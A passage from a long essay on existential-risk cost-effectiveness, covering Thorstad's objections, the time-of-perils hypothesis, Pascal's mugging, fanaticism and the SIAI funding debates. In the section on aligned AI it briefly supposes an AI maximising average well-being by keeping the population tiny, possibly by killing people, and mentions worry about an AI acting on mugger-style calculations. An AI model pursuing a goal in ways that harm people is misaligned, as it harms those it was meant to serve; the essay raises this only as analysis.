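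This shows that Bostrom's estimate holds only if later centuries are extremely safe, but a project today wouldn't have to make them that safe. If they were going to be that safe anyway, lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 would be worth roughly what he says.

Estimates can just as easily leave out other present dangers, even though someone saved from a pandemic, or their descendants, may still die in a nuclear war. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad recalculates the cost assuming that total existential risk is 20% per century and that the project only reduces risk this century. It rises to between $35,000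 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

There may also be far fewer future people than the Earth could support. In one projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Bostrom's reduction in risk would then save at most about 300 future lives in expectation. Groups with high birth rates might reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that their birth rates are also falling fast and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. The projection is a good reason to doubt estimates based on how many people the Earth could support, but a weaker reason to believe the 30 billion figure, because demographers have no record of forecasting over centuries.

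Later extinction risk still matters even if humanity settles other stars. Christian Tarsney compared a million-dollar project to reduce extinction risk with global health work costing the same, assuming humanity would expand at a tenth of the speed of light. The extinction-risk project was better if the later risk of extinction stayed below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

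### If the danger is temporary

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, it is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. If the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f r (1-r)^{N-1} V_{\text{safe}}$$

where $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is never more than $v$. The second can be enormous, because it is the extra chance of getting through every dangerous century multiplied by the value of the long, safe future that follows.

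Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

A small reduction in existential risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is tiny. If the period lasted fifty centuries, humanity would almost certainly die out before it ended, so the level of risk afterward would hardly matter.

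On this hypothesis, pessimism about the present need not weaken the case for reducing the risk. If the danger lasts only one century, the formula becomes $f r (v + V_{\text{safe}})$, so doubling the risk doubles the value of the same proportional cut. People who think AI will either destroy humanity or make it safe within a few decades believe something like this, so they can consistently hold that the risk is very high and that reducing it is extremely valuable.

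### Uncertainty about the model

The time of perils hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely to be true. A reader commenting on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gives a probability of only 5% to a scenario in which the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and one in a million per century after that. The reader then estimates that a relative reduction of one hundred-millionth in this century's risk is worth at least 70,000 lives.

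The stated assumptions actually give an expected value of about 19,000 lives, with Bostrom's population of a billion. If the story is true, the cut in risk is worth about 390,000 lives, and a 5% chance of that is worth about 19,000. If the risk stays constant, the cut is worth 10 lives. Nearly all the expected value therefore comes from a story that the reader thinks is probably false.

This is the right way to combine the two models if we want the expected value. Using a single best guess for the future risk would be the same mistake as using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. But the 5% now matters as much as anything in the model, and the reader's main reason for it is that there are several plausible routes to safety and the future is hard to predict. Someone who gave the story one chance in a million would get less than half a life from it. (Whether very small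 probabilities deserve their full weight is a further dispute.)

Thorstad draws a different lesson from the uncertainty. If well-known calculations overlooked three factors that change the answer so much, they have probably overlooked others, and we may not know whether those would raise or lower it. This is a reason to distrust any particular astronomical figure, but it doesn't show that the true value is small.

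### A case that needs no long future

The next table again uses Gowers's reduction in the risk of 0.1 percentage points. Every row except the first also counts future people. The rows with a risk per century assume ten billion lives in each century.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 million |
| 30 billion more people are born, then nobody | 38 million |
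| The risk is 20% in every century | 50 million |
| The risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80 billion |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives, with no later risk | 10 trillion |

The first three figures differ by at most a factor of about six, and the last two are thousands of times larger. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's objections should therefore still value the reduction in risk at millions of lives. He agrees that his arguments do little to challenge projects whose benefits to people alive today justify their cost.

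The larger figures matter when a cut in the risk costs too much to justify by present lives alone, or when someone has to choose between reducing extinction risk and saving lives in ordinary ways. If a donor could save 20 million people now for the price of Gowers's cut, she would have to count future people to prefer the cut.

### What could end the time of perils

Pessimists usually blame new technology for the present risk. Thorstad argues that since future technology will be more powerful, pessimists should expect the risk to rise unless they can explain why it won't.

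One explanation is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested this, and Ord develops the idea by comparing humanity to a young person who has yet to learn patience and prudence. Thorstad considers what would change if all countries acted as one and cared about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people they care about by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4%, the factor would be about 25, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by two thousand. The comparison is rough, because caring about 25 times as many people need not make the world exactly 25 times as safe. Still, nobody has explained in detail how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by that much.

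Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under some conditions, the risk first grows and then shrinks towards zero.

But the dangers that worry pessimists most come from advances in technology rather than consumption. Safety research can be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay.

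Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from these at only one in ten thousand per century, compared with one in six for all risks this century. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. People living around other stars might eventually have years of warning because of the distance, but probably not for many thousands of years.

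Thorstad leaves out the argument that aligned AI would end the danger, saying it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, because people worried about AI rely on that argument most. In the version he mentions, AI puts civilisation under the control of a single authority that can manage every existential risk. That authority could detect engineered diseases early, enforce disarmament and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Unlike a growth in wisdom, this would work quickly and could plausibly reduce many risks at once.

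The controlling system would also have to keep working. A risk of 0.01% per century means that humanity survives for ten thousand centuries on average. If the system had even a 1% chance per century of breaking down or developing disastrous goals, the top row of Thorstad's table would apply again, and the project would be worth at most 1.6v. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that humanity would be permanently safe under an aligned and corrigible AI. It also says that advanced AI could lower the risk from other causes or raise it, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

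By this argument, some ways of surviving are also worth more than others. In the invented example at the start, a treaty and alignment research each lowered p(doom) to 24%. If aligned AI would end the time of perils, the research would be worth much more, because humanity would still face its other dangers after a treaty. Otherwise, the treaty might be just as good.

Thorstad's objections show that the usual arguments for a time of perils are weak. They don't show that risk will stay high, which also needs an argument. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries, and it is hard to see what would justify such confidence in its extinction. If Ord's estimate of natural risk is right, humanity faced a risk of about 0.01% per century for most of its past. A probability of a few per cent for a return to that level seems reasonable,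 and it is enough for future people to account for most of the value in the calculation.

### Whether survival leads to the best futures

The arithmetic so far holds only if a future saved from extinction is as good as the average future in which humanity survives. It may not be, because a world that barely avoids catastrophe could differ from one that was never in much danger.

Suppose the best futures are worth 100 units and mediocre ones 1 unit. If 10% of surviving worlds reach one of the best futures, survival is worth 10.9 units on average, and an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.109 units. But if worlds that narrowly survive are badly governed or fearful, perhaps only 1% of them reach one of the best futures. Their average value is then about 2 units, and the extra percentage point is worth less than a fifth as much.

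If so much depends on reaching the best futures, it may be better to work directly on making them more likely. With an 80% chance of survival, raising the share of the best futures from 10% to 11% is worth about 0.79 units, about seven times as much as adding a percentage point to the chance of survival, with futures valued at the average. The comparison ignores cost, and nobody knows which gain is easier to achieve.

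Aligned AI wouldn't guarantee the best futures either. Growiec and Prettner describe three goals an AI concerned with human well-being might have. If it tried to maximise total well-being, it might create a huge population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average well-being, it might keep the population very small, possibly by killing people. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would redistribute wealth until everyone had the same amount. Most people would reject at least one of these worlds, so alignment research may greatly improve the future if it also helps people decide what they want an AI to pursue.

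### Whether survival is good on balance

All these calculations also assume that the future is worth having. Thorstad assigns every century a positive value, and Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody's well-being falls below zero while they are alive. This is usually a safe assumption for people alive today, since most of them want to go on living.

The assumption that survival is good is less safe for the distant future. If 90% of surviving worlds are worth 10 units and 10% are worth −50, survival is worth 4 units on average. If the bad worlds are worth −90, the average is zero and preventing extinction has no expected value. Someone who thinks the future could contain suffering on a vast scale therefore can't ignore the bad worlds just because they are unlikely, any more than they could ignore a small chance of a wonderful future.

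This is a reason to look closely at how a project prevents extinction. If it works by making a cruel world government permanent, it lowers the risk of extinction but not existential risk, because humanity loses its prospects either way.

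## Very small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

If humanity's future could hold 10^36 lives, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for a settled Milky Way, then raising the probability of that future by 10^-30 is worth a million lives in expectation. Many people feel that the reasoning has gone wrong by this point. Nobody could measure a change that small, and almost any act might cause one.

### The mugger's threat

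Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this worry its best-known form in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

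The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who maximises expected value has to multiply the number of deaths threatened by the probability that the threat is real, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that the result is still enormous even if that probability has a million zeros after the decimal point. Giving bigger threats lower probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. A few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number, so the size of the threat grows much faster than its probability falls.

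One reply is that the stranger might just as well kill those people *because* you paid, so the possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky accepts a similar reply to Pascal's original wager, which recommends belief in God for the chance of an infinite reward. There could also be a god who punishes belief, and the infinities are the same size. With finite numbers, though, the possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. A commenter points out that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and even a tiny imbalance multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is enormous.

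Yudkowsky would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why. He was mainly worried about an AI that would act on the calculation when a human would dismiss it. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite" and Pascal hands over his wallet.

According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" in a comment on the original post. He argued that very few people can ever decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 others, so we should divide the probability of being one of them by roughly that number, which cancels the threat. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make us dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to act on. In Bostrom's future of 10^16 lives, the eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the total. The penalty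 would make it very unlikely from the start that our generation decides what happens to the rest, and we would need strong evidence about AI to overcome it.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

The problem doesn't depend on maximising expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. This looks like a good trade, so the person accepts, and the devil keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10^21 times, and dies that night.

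Every possible view of these trades has an unpleasant consequence:

- A *reckless* view accepts them all. It will give up any guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a big enough prize.
- A *timid* view stops somewhere. At that point it refuses a minute extra risk however much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* view says that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

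Beckstead and Thomas set the non-transitive view aside. They test timidity with a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might prefer this to a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however vast. Now suppose the prize saves 10,000 lives instead, except that one win in a hundred malfunctions and saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. We can then multiply the main prize by ten again, save one fewer life in the malfunction, and repeat this until the malfunction saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number must be better than the original raffle.

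Recklessness, which other philosophers call fanaticism, has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Even someone who is only unsure whether recklessness is right will end up following the reckless theory if they handle that uncertainty by maximising expected value across moral theories.

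### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts these consequences. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research in speculative physics. The research has perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson grants that choosing the research seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in a hundred as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million.

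These experiments show that people confuse one small probability with another. They are weaker evidence against the judgment of someone who understands how small one in 10^100 is and still refuses. Wilkinson's better arguments concern what else we would have to believe if we rejected fanaticism.

Someone might say that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives is never better than saving a million people for certain, however many lives are at stake. She may still think that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one person for certain. But if we multiply the number of lives on both sides by a million, she can no longer prefer the gamble, even though only the scale has changed. To avoid this, she could say that no benefit at those odds, however large, is better than even the smallest certain benefit. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty,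 there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

Wilkinson's last argument concerns events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If we are uncertain enough about how much good or bad those events contained, then for every possible total of value, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach it. Nearly everyone agrees that such an option is better. A person who rejects fanaticism would therefore have to favour the long shot now, while knowing that if she studied the Indus Valley until she had no uncertainty left, she would stop favouring it whatever she found.

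How much uncertainty this takes depends on the odds. On Wilkinson's figures, a spread of uncertainty about as large as the safe benefit divided by the probability of the prize is enough, provided that extreme values are likely enough. If the safe option saves one life and the odds of the prize are one in a billion, that spread is about a billion lives. Wilkinson reports an argument by Christian Tarsney that reasonable people are at least that uncertain about the universe. At odds of one in 10^100, the spread would be about 10^100 lives. The argument is therefore a strong reason to take one-in-a-billion chances seriously, but a weaker reason to pay the mugger.

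### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) for treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. A standard argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. Monton replies that we each have only one life, which is too short for extreme gambles to average out.

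The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) gives an example in which each trade has a 10^-21 probability of creating 10^100 happy lives. Someone who made one trade a second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion trades, and the probability that none succeeded would be 99.9999999998%.

Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so it may be good policy for all of them to take such gambles even if each will probably lose. This works only if the odds are high enough. At odds of one in a billion per trade, a person who made a trade every second for 60 years would win about twice. At odds of about one in 10^21, if all eight billion people alive traded at that rate for 60 years, the chance that even one trade succeeded would be about 1.5%.

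The main difficulty for Monton is deciding what counts as one outcome. Ten years of happy life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, and a person who ignored them all would see no reason to want the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that every such procedure leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Cibinel thinks that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

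### Distrusting the estimate

We can also refuse the mugger without ignoring any probability, by doubting the calculation that makes his offer look valuable. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a 2025 post, notes that a person who maximises expected value over finite stakes need not accept the estimates uncritically.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, developed this idea in 2011 in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. An estimate is only one piece of evidence. If a project is a thousand times better than anything else according to a rough estimate, the estimate probably contains a large error, and we should move it most of the way back towards what we expected beforehand (our "prior").

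Suppose our prior for a project's value is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, in whatever unit we choose. A study then gives an estimate $X$, whose error has variance $s^2$. By Bayes' rule, the adjusted estimate is an average of 0 and $X$, in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

$$\frac{1 \times 0 + \frac{1}{s^2} \times X}{1 + \frac{1}{s^2}} = \frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

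An estimate of 1,000 with a typical error of 1,000 becomes 1,000 divided by 1,000,001, or about 0.001. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes about 0.1. So if the error grows in proportion to the claim, a mugger who names a bigger number makes the offer worth less. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1 would shrink only to 500.

The result depends heavily on the prior, as the next table shows for the same estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000. (The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the variance.)

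| Prior for the project's value, with mean 0 | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation of 10 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of 100 | 9.9 |
| Standard deviation of 1,000 | 500 |
| 99.9% chance that the standard deviation is 1, 0.1% chance that it is 1,000 | 0.45 |

The prior in the top row gives a project less than one chance in 10^23 of being worth more than 10, so it nearly rules out exceptional projects before we look at the evidence. The bottom row allows one chance in a thousand that this project comes from a much more variable group, which raises the answer about 450-fold. But this kind of allowance also makes us vulnerable to the mugger again. If we always give some fixed probability, however small, to the possibility that projects vary as widely as he claims, the adjusted value of his offer grows with the number he names.

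The answer changes again if errors multiply instead of adding. Suppose projects typically differ in value by a factor of ten and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Applying the same formula to logarithms reduces an estimate of 1,000 to about 2. This is still a drastic cut, but 2 is twice the value of a typical project under this prior, whereas the 0.001 in the original example is close to zero. However, the logarithmic version leaves out projects that do harm, so it overvalues some work on AI.

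Karnofsky is surely right that a weak estimate should barely change our minds. But to choose the prior, we need to know how good the best projects are, and we can't learn that from his formula. We also shouldn't make the prior more sceptical just because the stakes are high. In a discussion of Karnofsky's 2012 critique of SIAI, Yudkowsky warned against confusing large consequences with improbability. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it was never improbable, because standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

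### Whether work on AI risk is a mugging

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with huge stakes. Whether the term applies to work on AI depends partly on which probability we mean.

Most estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are not tiny. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is far above any probability the mugger could claim. Only the few forecasters who put it below one in a million are close to dismissing it as too improbable.

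The effect of the whole field need not be tiny either. In the invented example at the start, everyone's work on alignment together added 9 percentage points to the chance of survival. But if those 9 points cost $72 billion, a single donor who gives $1,000 has, on average, about one chance in 800 million of determining whether humanity survives. The donation saves ten lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

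Voters are in a similar position. Suppose that before a million of a candidate's supporters vote, the candidate is equally likely to have any margin from five million votes behind to five million ahead. Each supporter then has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. If they all ignore that chance and stay home, the candidate's chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points. Similarly, if each of 72 million donors decided that one in 800 million was too small to bother with, humanity would lose the 9 percentage points.

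Many payments to the mugger, by contrast, would together still have a negligible chance of making a difference. One donor might share equally with ten million others in reducing the risk by one percentage point, while another alone funds a scheme with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe. Each donor has the same one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference, so they are treated alike both by expected value and by a probability threshold applied to each person's act separately. But the first donor's chance is small because many people share the work, whereas the second donor's scheme will almost certainly fail.

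A threshold applied to the combined effect of a group of acts would separate these cases, if we could agree on which acts belong together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers seatbelts as a way of reducing a person's overall risk. It agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice whatever for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that if we consider each decision as part of a longer series, all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

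The comparison with voting assumes that the field as a whole achieves something. We know that officials count votes, but nobody knows whether research done now will help to align a superintelligence. If we are only 10% confident that the field can deliver its 9 points, and otherwise expect it to achieve nothing, the $1,000 donor still saves one life in expectation. But if the chance that any of the work helps is one in a trillion, all 72 million donors together have no better chance than that of helping, so the number of donors doesn't answer the Pascal's mugging objection.

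The charge is also more serious when the case for a project depends on vast numbers of future people. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. He asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. If 10^36 lives are at stake, the pint needs to improve humanity's prospects by only 10^-36 to save a life in expectation. Someone who would refuse to buy the pint but would fund a research grant has to explain the difference, and the size of the stakes can't explain it because the stakes are the same in both cases. She could point to evidence that the grant will reduce the risk by much more than a pint would. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still give great weight to the far future, according to a forum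 *Summary* of her work.

### Yudkowsky's advice to SIAI

Yudkowsky did not want SIAI's supporters to argue like the mugger. In a LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he kept telling them never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thought this answer sounds like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability, and like something people say when their argument is weak, which listeners may sense. It also leaves the claim that the risk is small unchallenged, and he thought that in practice this claim wins the argument unless somebody attacks it "directly and aggressively". He insisted that existential risks from AI "are not under 5%".

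This is good advice for anyone who shares his estimate, because they would concede something they don't believe by giving the forbidden answer. But the answer isn't a bad argument in itself. Even a 0.1% risk of extinction means millions of expected deaths, and a sceptic who accepts that figure should want to know how cheaply the risk could be reduced. Winning the argument about 5% also wouldn't show that a donation is worthwhile, since the donor's effect could be one in 800 million or zero at the same level of risk.

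Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the 5% in that comment, and one reader asked for a summary of the case for it. Later surveys make the figure seem less unusual than it may have seemed then, though the superforecasters' estimates are well below it.

Another participant in the thread agreed that the risk was at least 5% but would still avoid debating the number. He preferred to interest people in existential risks generally, and then point out that AI is much harder to understand than the others, which he considered dangerous in itself. This approach avoids relying on a figure that nobody can defend. But our poor understanding of AI doesn't show that the risk is high. It is a better argument for studying how large the risk is than for any particular way of reducing it.

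A critic made a more radical version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument before they did, calling the probability practically worthless. The critic argued that our descendants, knowing much more, might conclude that the danger had been very low or very high. Someone replied that a lack of confidence affects the spread of an estimate, not its average. The critic answered that we do need the probability to guide our actions, but can hardly expect two people to agree on it.

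## When a small reduction justifies supporting an organisation

Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, but nobody sells percentage points. A donor can only pay an organisation to do some work and hope that the risk falls. She can therefore accept that small reductions are extremely valuable and still have no reason to give to a particular group. To decide, she needs to know:

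- how much the organisation's work changes the risk for each dollar it spends
- whether that change is a fall or a rise
- what would have happened without her gift
- what else the money could do.

Some researchers call a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe a "microdoom". With eight billion people alive, averting a microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people with bed nets would cost $40 million, at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 a life. So a donor who counts only people alive today should prefer an organisation to bed nets if it averts a microdoom for less than $40 million or, equivalently, removes 0.01 percentage points of risk for less than $4 billion.

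Suppose an organisation spends $10 million and averts 100 microdooms, at a cost of $100,000 each. If other donors would have replaced nine-tenths of a donor's gift had she not given, she adds only a tenth of it, and her cost per microdoom rises to $1 million (unless those donors do something equally good with the money they save). If there is also a 40% chance that the work raises the risk by as much as it was supposed to lower it, the expected effect shrinks by four-fifths and the cost reaches $5 million. In this example she should still give, but the expected effect of her money is a fiftieth of what she would calculate from the organisation's own figures.

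### The dispute over SIAI

People first debated these questions at length between 2010 and 2012, in arguments about SIAI. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky said he thought AI carried enormous risks and that people were wrong to laugh them off, but he didn't consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. A reader asked whether any ordinary charity could match one that achieved even a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky accepted the literal claim that none could, but he saw "an enormous gulf" between that claim and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. It bothered him that the arguments for these charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about their specific proposals and staff.

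The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower the risk by one in a billion, and that taking such a chance is no more a Pascal's mugging than voting is. But if we count only people alive today, that reduction would save eight lives in expectation, which bed nets would save for $40,000. Someone who gives more than that over her lifetime would save more lives by funding nets. Beckstead allowed that other options might have a higher expected return. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any threshold, though he accepted that a person who felt sure it was over 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

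On LessWrong, the reader who started the 2010 thread about SIAI's claims asked SIAI to publish its probabilities. He wanted a formula that people could fill in with their own values, like the published calculations about deflecting asteroids. One person replied that asteroids are a much easier case, because their paths are predictable and the Moon's craters record past impacts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected the exercise to produce a range so wide that nobody could conclude much from it.

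One participant did offer figures, assuming a 1% chance that AI causes extinction within a century and that spending $10 million a year would cut that chance by a tenth. He estimated that this would save a million lives for $1 billion, or $1,000 each. But with almost seven billion people alive at the time, his assumptions give nearly seven million lives, at about $145 each. The reader who had asked for numbers was not persuaded, because he saw no reason to believe the 1%.

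### One in a billion

In the most heated exchange, a mathematics graduate student posting as multifoliaterose told Yudkowsky that he had less than one chance in a billion of playing a critical role in the Friendly AI project he was working on.

Another reader tried to show that this was far too low. He said nobody could reasonably put the probability of AGI in the not-too-distant future below one in a hundred. If the project then had ten critical roles and people filled them at random, a one-in-a-billion chance would require 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. Only 3.3 million people worked in computing and mathematical occupations, and perhaps one in a hundred of them, or 33,000, had heard of Friendly AI. Sharing ten roles among 33,000 people, and multiplying by the one-in-a-hundred chance of AGI, gives Yudkowsky a chance of about one in 330,000.

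Another reply was that a one-in-a-billion chance requires about nine independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, and near certainty that all nine are necessary. If there is even a 1% chance that only three are necessary, the overall chance is at least one in 100,000.

The critic answered that mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, so it made no sense to share the roles out equally. He could think of only two people without a relevant doctorate who had produced memorable mathematics in the past 70 years. He also objected that the calculation assumed somebody would build friendly AI before unfriendly AI. These are good reasons for an estimate below one in 330,000, but they hardly justify confidence that the figure is thousands of times smaller.

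The two sides were also estimating different things. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the critic explained that his estimate was of the chance that Yudkowsky would build a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer collaborators. It left out Yudkowsky's advocacy and networking, which the critic thought might be highly significant. Even if the estimate was right, it wasn't enough to decide whether to fund SIAI, because donations also paid for the advocacy and networking.

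Another participant told the critic that he couldn't speak credibly about donations without estimating, at least to the nearest power of ten, how much a dollar given to SIAI changed the risk. Someone replied that nobody could estimate this even to within ten powers of ten, and that donors need to know only whether a donation raises or lowers the risk and which of two options does more. That is enough to choose between two similar groups, since a donor can judge that one has better staff and plans without knowing how much either lowers the risk. But to choose between SIAI and bed nets, the donor needs some idea of whether SIAI averts a microdoom for more or less than $40 million.

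### Whether a gift to SIAI raised the risk

The same critic had argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that donations to SIAI made a catastrophe more likely. Yudkowsky had said, for example, that he knew of nobody who could take over his project if he died. The critic knew clever people who found such claims so implausible that they became less willing to think about existential risk at all. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at SIAI, agreed that the organisation had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect on the cause's reputation was good.

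The critic suggested that donors withhold their money from SIAI and promise to give it if the staff became more careful. A conditional gift could achieve more than an unconditional one, but only if it is large enough for the organisation to notice. In 2014 he added a note saying that his picture of the organisation had been somewhat unrepresentative and that the criticisms no longer applied to SIAI.

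*Other Existential Risks* (2010) separated the claim that an organisation with SIAI's resources should work on AI from the claim that SIAI was the most cost-effective place to donate. Supporters tended to treat the two as one. According to the paper, the first claim needed a numerical comparison with other existential risks, which SIAI had not published. Some supporters argued that AI deserved priority because so few people worked on it. The paper replied that people may neglect a problem because they know they can't do anything about it.

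Shulman had a better explanation for the neglect. Governments pay for defences against disease because they fear ordinary epidemics, and they try to prevent nuclear war because of the deaths it would cause even if humanity survived. These efforts also reduce the risk of extinction. AI had not caused smaller disasters that would give people a similar reason to act. If that was why few people worked on AI risk, there could still be easy gains for the first people to try.

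### Karnofsky's critique and SIAI's answers

By 2011 the argument had shifted to what SIAI would do with more money. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn thought SIAI had enough money for its current activities but could use more to expand its search for technical answers. Karnofsky asked whether SIAI's team was capable of finding those answers at that time or should concentrate on raising awareness.

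In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case against funding the institute (SIAI). He argued that SIAI's claims about the importance of its work were both wrong and badly argued, and that its work might even increase the danger from AI. He also doubted that it had the right structure and staff. Many people had told him that even a small chance that SIAI was right justified supporting it. He rejected this and pointed out that SIAI's own representatives wanted support only if the organisation had strong arguments and worked effectively.

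Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in SIAI's writing. Karnofsky counted this concession in SIAI's favour, because an organisation that recognises its problems is more likely to fix them.

In his full response, Muehlhauser argued that a donor who cares above all about existential risk should compare SIAI with other groups that try to reduce it, whereas Karnofsky compared SIAI with every organisation that asks for donations. Muehlhauser added that SIAI had already attracted donors and talent and had learned how to run an unusual kind of organisation, so it was better to improve it than to start another. A commenter was persuaded that this was a reason not to start a rival, but saw little evidence in it that SIAI or a rival would reduce the risk. He proposed that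 SIAI publish a detailed six-month plan and hold donations in escrow, returning them if it didn't raise enough to carry out the plan. Muehlhauser liked the idea but estimated that it would take 40 to 100 hours of work that the staff couldn't spare.

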